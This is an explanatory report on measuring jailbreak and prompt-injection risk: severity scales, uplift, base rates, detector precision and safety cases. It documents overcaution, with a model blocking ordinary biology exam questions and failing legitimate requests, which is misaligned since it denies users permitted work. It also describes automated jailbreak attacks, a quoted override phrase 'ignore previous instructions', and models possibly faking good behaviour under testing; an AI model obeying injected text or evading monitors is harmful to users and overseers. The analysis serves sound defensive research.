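| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
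| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If the score is 0, the assessment stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level.

The assessor may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. A developer therefore can't calculate a high level and then argue it down, but could still give low scores on the axes in the first place.

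An ASR provides evidence for only some of these scores. A high rate per attempt suggests that a jailbreak is easy to weaponize, and a high rate across many different tasks suggests breadth. Neither rate measures capability gain, which requires a comparison with other tools.

Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes, while another scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability. Both total 7, even though the second gives much more help to far fewer people. A government might reasonably want to treat them very differently.

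Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A severity level therefore needs a date, because it can fall even if the model behaves the same way.

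The Fable 5 dispute would have depended almost entirely on the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic's replication captures everything the technique could do, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. If officials were right that it gave access to part of Mythos's ability, that ease would have raised the level. Both sides could have used the scale to see which experiment to run, though the scale alone would not have settled the disagreement.

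### Criticism, rivals and adoption

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS is useful as a common language but a poor guide to what to fix first, because its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A US federal directive has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS scores with a decision procedure called SSVC.

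The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model can access. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber makes this criticism, and it is a good one, although the writer is a founding member of a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System run by the security organisation OWASP, and would like the work to move there.

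A more basic problem is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but point out that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate severity. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also think a developer's leadership should have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and that the decision should appear in published statistics. Eventually, they want an independent organisation to do the grading.

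They also credit Anthropic with opening an unusually transparent reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme doesn't pay for submissions and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

CNAS proposes four different axes for governments. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly correspond to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth seems a useful addition because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agent tasks.

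Other scoring systems are already in use. 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month. Resilient Cyber warns that the worst outcome would be for every developer and regulator to use a different scale.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of the CJS axes. Agreement among the large developers would reduce the risk of incompatible scales, but the companies would still set the rules for judging their own models.

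### Does low uplift mean low risk?

The case for giving capability gain so much weight is that safeguards only prevent harm if the attacker can't easily get the same help elsewhere. We can write the uplift from a jailbreak as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(attack succeeds with the jailbroken model) − P(attack succeeds with the best alternative)

If an attacker has an 80% chance of success with the jailbroken model and a 79% chance with the alternative, the jailbreak adds only one percentage point, even if its ASR is 100%. A model that anyone can jailbreak may therefore add very little risk. This argument is sound, but it depends on which alternative is chosen, and it can lead to the wrong conclusion even when every measurement is correct.

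People can disagree about which attacker to consider. Anthropic reserves its highest score for expert-level output or help that significantly speeds up experts. A jailbreak that makes thousands of beginners moderately competent would score lower, although it might cause more harm in total. The value of saved time is also hard to judge. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the framework can treat a jailbreak as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. By that standard, a weaker model that eventually finds the same flaw does not fully replace one that finds it in minutes.

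Small gains on each step of an attack can also add up. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an attacker using existing tools has an 80% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a jailbroken model raises the chance for each step to 88%, the overall chance rises to about 28%. An assessor who looked at the steps separately might call each gain small, but the attack has become 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

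The CJS scale only partly addresses this. Breadth counts for more when a technique covers several steps, and an assessor can raise the level of jailbreaks that work together. But the assessment stops when capability gain is 0, and the draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor could still raise the level of such a finding.

The same thing can happen over successive releases. If each new model helps attackers 5% more than the last, and assessors compare it only with its predecessor, no single release looks important. After 20 releases, attackers have about 2.7 times as much help as they started with.

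The hardest problem is that each developer can point to another's weak model. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of success with either model A or model B, and a 10% chance with neither. Withdrawing only one model changes nothing, because the attacker can use the other. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its model provides no uplift, yet together the two models raise the attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points.

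If the baseline for judging a jailbreak includes every available model, poor safeguards at xAI or Google make jailbreaks of Fable 5 look less severe. This is a realistic concern because, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to break than Fable 5. However, a poorly safeguarded model can substitute for Fable 5 only on tasks that it can actually do.

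A developer can use its own models as a baseline. Anthropic names eight models as able to reproduce the exploit demonstration. Five are its own and two are OpenAI's, and the US government could have restricted all seven. The result for the eighth, Kimi K2.7, is the most persuasive in Anthropic's replication because the model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a US order would not have taken it away from attackers.

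Assessors could deal with this by measuring uplift twice, first against everything now available and then against only the tools that nobody can withdraw, such as public scanners and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The first figure estimates what a government would gain by restricting one model, and the second what it would gain by holding every developer to the same standard.

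## How do base rates turn a success rate into expected harm?

Uplift describes a single successful attack. To estimate the total harm from a weakness, we also need to know how many people will try to exploit it and what happens when they succeed.

### From a success rate to expected harm

We can write expected harm as a product of four numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success causes harm × size of the harm

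A per-attempt ASR supplies only the second number. Uplift affects the third, because harm that the attacker would have caused anyway doesn't count.

Anthropic reports that in its September tests of Fable 5.1, single attempts from Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 1,000 successes. An attacker could plausibly make that many attempts, because mass email costs almost nothing to send.

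The table compares this with two other cases. Apart from the 0.1%, all the numbers are invented.

| Case | Attempts per year | Success rate | Chance that a success causes harm | Size of the harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections against an email agent | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Jailbreak that makes a shop's chatbot write rude poems | 200 | 100% | 1% | $500 | $1,000 |
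| Jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon | 10 | 1% | 0.1% | $100 billion | $10 million |

Attacks on the chatbot succeed every time, but almost nobody has a reason to try one, and usually only the person who asked for the poem sees it. Jailbreaks that reveal Claude's system prompt (its standing instructions) matter even less. Anthropic leaves them out of its severity scale, partly because it publishes those prompts itself.

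The biological case has the fewest attempts but by far the largest expected harm, so even rare attacks can justify strong safeguards. However, the estimate depends heavily on the chance that a successful attack causes harm, which we can't determine from a red team's results. If that chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the expected harm falls from $10 million to $100,000.

An average also doesn't show how much the harm can vary from year to year. If the million injections are copies of one email, they will tend to succeed or fail together. The average may still be 1,000 successes, but the number in any one year will probably be either close to zero or far above 1,000.

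The four numbers also affect each other. Google observes that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits, so if an attack starts working ten times as often, more people will probably try it. Attempts may be rare today partly because safeguards work, so a low base rate is a poor argument for weakening them.

### Red-team attacks are not a sample of real traffic

Multiplying a red team's ASR by the number of real attacks predicts how many will succeed only if those attacks resemble the red team's, and red teams choose theirs for other reasons. Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 contest attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked, so it knew its target more exactly than real attackers usually do.

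Without filters designed for prompt injection, an older version of Shade succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. A newer version, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.9% against the same model in the same scenarios. Multiplying each rate by a million real attempts would give about 93,000 and 569,000 successes, while the benchmark's 0.1% would give 1,000. We can't treat any of these numbers as a forecast, because nobody knows how closely real attackers resemble either version of Shade or the attacks in the benchmark.

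Real traffic mixes weak and strong attacks. Suppose 99.9% of injections are old templates that work once in 10,000 attempts, and 0.1% are skilled attacks that work half the time. The overall success rate is 0.06%, and more than 80% of the successes come from the skilled attacks.

The mixture won't stay the same, because capable attackers repeat whatever works. If other people copy the skilled attack until it makes up 10% of all attempts, the overall rate rises to about 5% without any change to the model. Willison similarly considers a prompt injection filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless as security, because an attacker will look for the few that still get through. He is right about attackers who search for those exceptions, but his judgment is too harsh if most attackers never do.

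### How common are real attacks?

The best independent measurement covers prompt injections on public websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million.

Site operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites, often to identify or deter AI systems that collect web content. Others were meant to improve a company's reputation in AI summaries. Most of the injections were not attempts to steal anything. Visitors had added only 220 of the 12,075 injections in the archive, for instance in forum comments. In a larger collection that included results from two other search services, the most common template told the model to return random numbers.

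Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise affected pages. The models followed the hidden instructions at most 8% of the time, and only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was left in place. An agent that read pages at random and followed 1% of the injections it encountered would follow about one per 12 million pages.

That calculation probably understates the danger to agents. Agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker will put injections where agents are likely to look. The archive also leaves out private email and shared documents. A search for known phrases misses disguised attacks, so the count is a lower bound, as trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) emphasises.

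Google searched the same archive and reached a similar conclusion. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files, but little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

There is no comparable figure for jailbreaks. Developers' threat reports describe only the attackers they have caught. In one, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, these were only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis. To calculate a base rate, we would also need the total number of banned accounts, the number of accounts overall, and an estimate of how many attackers went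 unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been public for only about two months of that period.

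After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can miss a jailbreak that evades the company's monitoring.

Other sources suggest that misuse is substantial but a small share of use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers' use of generative models has become "industrial-scale". Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), of the data company Scale AI, write in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Both can be true, because a tiny share of billions of requests is still many requests.

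### When almost every alarm is false

Low base rates cause a different problem for the filters meant to catch attacks. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would do on a balanced test set and in a deployment where one request in 100,000 is malicious.

| | Test set: 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless requests | Deployment: 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious |
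|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 990 | 99 |
| False alarms | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 99.9% | 1% |

Statisticians call the last row the detector's precision. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = πd/(πd + (1 − π)f)

When malicious requests are this rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 would still have a precision of 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for half the alarms to be true.

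Khodayari and colleagues' search shows the same effect in real data. Their phrases matched 20,350 pages in the archive, but 10,674 of those had no injection. The false-alarm rate was only about one page in 112,000, yet more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms. Many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Google had the same difficulty, so it used a language model to sort the matches and then had people check the results.

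Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only blocks the request, one harmless request in 1,000 fails, which many users would tolerate. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the 10,099 alarms take more than 800 hours. If the company bans every user who sets off an alarm, about 99% of the bans are mistakes.

A second check can raise precision considerably. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens all traffic with a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity and sends whatever the probe flags to a separate language model. If a second check in our example kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 94 true and 100 false alarms would remain, and the system would miss five more attacks. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless request that confuses one detector is more likely than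 average to confuse another.

Counting alarms per account also helps. If each innocent request has an independent 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, a user who makes 100 such requests has about a one in 6,500 chance of setting off three or more. But errors often cluster on particular people, such as a biology teacher who may repeatedly set off the same biology filter.

### How to reach 0% by refusing too much

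A system that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%. Less extreme over-refusal is harder to spot. For example, nobody could fully jailbreak an early prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests in one outside partner's test, with or without 30 public jailbreaks. According to SC Media, an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts and backtrack whenever it was blocked succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8.

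But some of this robustness must come from Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin. The model blocks requests that are probably harmless, so a disguised attack has to look very clearly safe to get through. We can't tell how much the margin contributes, because Anthropic didn't publish results for the same model with a narrower one.

According to the published figure, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, after which Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the disruption to harmless sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US misread it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

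The rate is also per session, not per request. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of requests at random, a session with 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. A filter that triggers in 5% of sessions may therefore be no more sensitive than one that flags 0.1% of requests.

The average can hide a much higher rate among a particular group of users. If 3% of sessions were about biology, the filters could have triggered in every one of them and still have triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. Something close to this seems to have happened. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

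*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous study on seconds0.pages.dev, tested Fable 5 on 120 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

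One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's extra safeguards. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The sample is also small, at 15 questions per subject. But 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely if the filter let through even a third of such questions.

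Blocks also distort measurements of what the model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

### Can a developer cut false positives without losing robustness?

A developer can reduce false positives by loosening a filter's threshold, but this lets more attacks through. Building a better filter may avoid that tradeoff. In August, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter on more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

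Some evidence suggests that the cyber filter itself improved. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 but resisted an automated attacker about as well. For biology, Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those useful for both research and weapons). But it doesn't give an ASR before and after the change, so an 85% fall in fallbacks could be purely an improvement or partly a loss of protection.

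A sensitive filter can also weaken a system. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1 with its newer injections, the cyber filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may often have triggered correctly, since the injected instructions could look like cyberattacks, but it handed the task to a model that was easier to hijack.

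### Reporting both rates at the same setting

Reports should always give an ASR alongside a false-positive rate measured with the same model, filters, thresholds and instructions. Otherwise a developer could measure the ASR with a strict filter and the false-positive rate with a lenient one, and report two accurate figures that no single system could achieve together.

Anthropic tested coding agents on 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, many of them on sensitive security topics, and ran each request ten times.

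| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Legitimate requests not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |

On the malicious requests, Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 and as well as Mythos 5. But it fails legitimate users about ten times as often as Opus 5 and three times as often as Mythos 5. With only 61 legitimate requests, two or three difficult ones could account for the whole difference between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

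Even when both rates are known, the better choice can depend on the base rate. In another of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 0.5% with its Claude.ai system prompt. With that prompt, the model also refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0% without it.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 legitimate requests on sensitive topics and 100 harmful ones. The system prompt prevents about five harmful answers and causes 340 needless refusals, so it is worth using if a harmful answer does at least 70 times as much damage as a needless refusal. With 10,000 harmful requests, it would prevent about 490 harmful answers for the same 340 refusals, and almost anyone would consider it worth using.

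However, Anthropic ran both tests without the extra filters that protect the public version. The 0.34% therefore leaves out the safety margin, which is probably the main reason Fable 5.1 turns away legitimate users. A developer should also publish the two rates for the system people use.

The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. Random traffic consists mostly of requests that no filter would block, so it gives a low false-positive rate, which shows how often the system will wrongly block an average user. Harmless requests close to the boundary give a much higher rate and show whether the system can tell a defender from an attacker. Oathout and colleagues test this by writing each topic in four versions and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases, so a model that refuses all four fails despite its ASR of 0%.

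## How do safety cases and release decisions use red-team results?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine the red-team results with estimates of attackers' effort, uplift and base rates. A safety case sets out that reasoning in steps so others can check each one.

### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this model does not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack". The developer breaks the claim into narrower ones until a test, a measurement or an expert's judgement can support each one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which ties every safety case to a given use in a given environment. The same model can therefore have a good safety case as a hosted chatbot and a poor one as a free download.

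*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument:

- inability, meaning that the model isn't capable of the harm;
- control, meaning that existing safeguards prevent the harm;
- trustworthiness, meaning that the model could do the harm but will consistently behave well.

An ASR is mainly evidence about control. If a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, it hardly matters how often attackers can get it to comply.

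### What the example safety case claims

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a control argument for an imaginary developer. The developer runs its model on its own servers, and without safeguards the model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

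The developer wants to show that the expected harm stays below some limit T. This requires several supporting claims:

- The model could push the risk above T only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work.
- The forecast risk for the next month is below T.
- If the risk starts rising towards T, the developer will correct it within a month.
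- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

If any of these is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Even a perfect red-team result supports only part of the second claim.

### Measuring effort instead of success

The developer asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to these requests, and can use any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards).

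Each red-teamer's result is a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. An ASR would include only the last point on that curve.

The curves are useful only if the red-teamers try hard. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for success, drop those who do much worse than their peers, and hire nobody who owns shares in the company.

The developer measures account bans separately, because constantly banning red-teamers would waste their time. In the main test, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second team finds out how long that takes by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. If a red-teamer spends 40 hours on jailbreaking and would have lost six accounts, and each new account takes five hours to get, their total is 70 hours. Experts then adjust for methods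 that are illegal for a red team to try.

### From effort to risk

An uplift model then estimates how many attackers would put up with that much work. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long attackers persist, and how their chance of success grows with time, both without the AI model and with an unguarded version of it.

Safeguards slow the attacker down. Suppose an attacker can use Q answers a week from an unguarded model, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra weeks. Then:

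p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

p_pre and p_post are the chances of success with the unguarded and the guarded model. For example, if r answers represent ten weeks of work and the safeguards add 15 weeks, an attacker has the same chance of success after 25 weeks with the guarded model as after ten with the unguarded one. In each scenario, the risk is a × D × the average chance of success across all attackers. The model's uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model at all.

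The table applies this method to 100 attackers a year, with invented numbers. In the fourth column, an attacker finds a universal jailbreak after two months and can then use the model freely. In the last column, every hour of useful answers takes three more hours of jailbreaking.

| Attackers, by how long they persist | No model | Unguarded model | One universal jailbreak | New jailbreak for each request |
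|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 persist for 1 month | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 30 persist for 3 months | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10 persist for 12 months | 1% | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.13 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.77 |

A patient red team would report a 100% ASR for both guarded systems, but one has almost three times the risk of the other. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, so the effort deters mainly impatient attackers, and the ten most persistent attackers account for 1.8 of the 2.1 expected successes. If the developer keeps blocking jailbreaks, attackers have to keep finding new ones, which moves the system towards the last column.

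Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative.

One assumption is that the number of attempts is the same whether or not the model exists. A capable assistant might lead more people to try. If it doubled the number of attackers in the table, the last three totals would double and the first would stay the same.

The experts' estimates are also very uncertain, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

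### How quickly the developer must respond

Once a model is public, far more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. The developer would retrain its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. If risk were still forecast to exceed T, the developer would have one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

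One simulation tested whether a month is fast enough by assuming that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example numbers used, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because a novice needs a long time to turn answers into harm.

That result depends on harm happening slowly. A month is far too long if an attacker can do serious damage within days or with a handful of answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Their example therefore probably doesn't cover much of cyber misuse, where one working exploit may be enough to do serious damage.

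Part of their evidence is also out of date. They argued that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, writing in May 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need new evidence to say this of a current model.

### The UK institute's principles

Clymer and colleagues built their example on five steps from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

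1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who the attackers are and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally let others review the reasoning.

The second step covers three types of safeguard. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop a user from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. An ASR usually measures only system safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly finds that today's evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after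 release.

### What 0% and 100% do to the argument

A 0% ASR supports the claim that the red team did not succeed with the budget it had. To reach a conclusion about real attackers, a developer also has to show that the red team was at least as capable as those attackers, that the test requests represent what they want, and that the public system has the same safeguards as the tested one. Adaptive tests help show that the red team was capable enough.

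A 0% success rate also gives the uplift model too little data. If no red-teamer fulfils any request, every effort curve is flat and there is no trend to extend, so the developer can only put a lower limit on the effort needed.

A 100% ASR defeats the claim that nobody can bypass the safeguards. It doesn't necessarily defeat a safety case that rests on something else:

- **Cost.** The case can survive if a jailbreak takes longer to find than most attackers will persist. It fails if a public jailbreak works within minutes.
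- **Monitoring and bans.** A jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals may still alert a separate monitor. The developer has to test whether the same attack can evade both.
- **Rapid repair.** The case can survive if the developer reliably blocks a jailbreak before anyone can do much harm with it.
- **Inability.** The case already assumes that the model will try to help, so a jailbreak doesn't contradict it.

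*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task shows a model's minimum level of capability. A model that fails might have succeeded with better prompting or tools, so an inability argument based on a 0% score on a test of dangerous skills also needs evidence that the testers tried hard enough.

### Why open-weight release is different

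Clymer and colleagues consider only models that people use through the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, several of their supporting claims fail. Users can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't monitor them, ban them or repair their copies, and it can't withdraw the model if the risk rises.

A safety case for an open-weight model should therefore assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. Even if a red team measured an ASR of 0% on the original version, the relevant figure in the table of 100 attackers is the 4.1 expected successes for the unguarded model.

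*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. For a hosted model, the difference between the two shows how much the model's safety depends on its safeguards. For an open-weight model, the results without safeguards matter most for assessing misuse risk.

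The developer can still argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It might leave harmful material out of the training data, although much of that material also has legitimate uses. It might also try to make the model unlearn the material, but Clymer and colleagues note that researchers have undone current unlearning methods. The developer can also argue that society can withstand the misuse, for example because defenders have already used AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit.

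Prompt injection is an exception to the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. A company that runs an open-weight agent wants it to resist hidden instructions, so it has reason to keep the defences against them. An ASR for prompt injection therefore remains useful after the weights are public, provided the company runs the model much as the testers did.

### What developers currently promise

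None of the three large developers' standards below takes the form of a maximum ASR.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after putting a specified set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. The current version (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models able to help make known chemical or biological weapons present a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

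Anthropic promises that the filters for its own models will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Testers found universal jailbreaks for those classifiers, so finding one for the newer filters would not by itself break the promise. Anthropic also plans for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined. That would make a 0% attack success rate in internal tests more convincing, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals on the company's safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

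Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The February 2026 report assesses the models' capabilities and safeguards together, whereas Anthropic describes the system cards it publishes at each release as narrower. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve it. This requirement is a useful check on the argument that a jailbreak adds little risk because other models are just as easy to misuse.

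OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the release of highly capable models until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting these rules. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

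OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

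| Developer | Standard for safeguards | Maximum ASR | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A strong case that jailbreaking is difficult to do reliably | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | None | Company leadership, advised by the internal group |
| Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse risk "tolerably low" | None | The company |

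### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice. Neither the Act nor the chapter sets a maximum ASR, and companies that sign the code define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

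California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It sets no maximum ASR either. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers both the California and EU rules.

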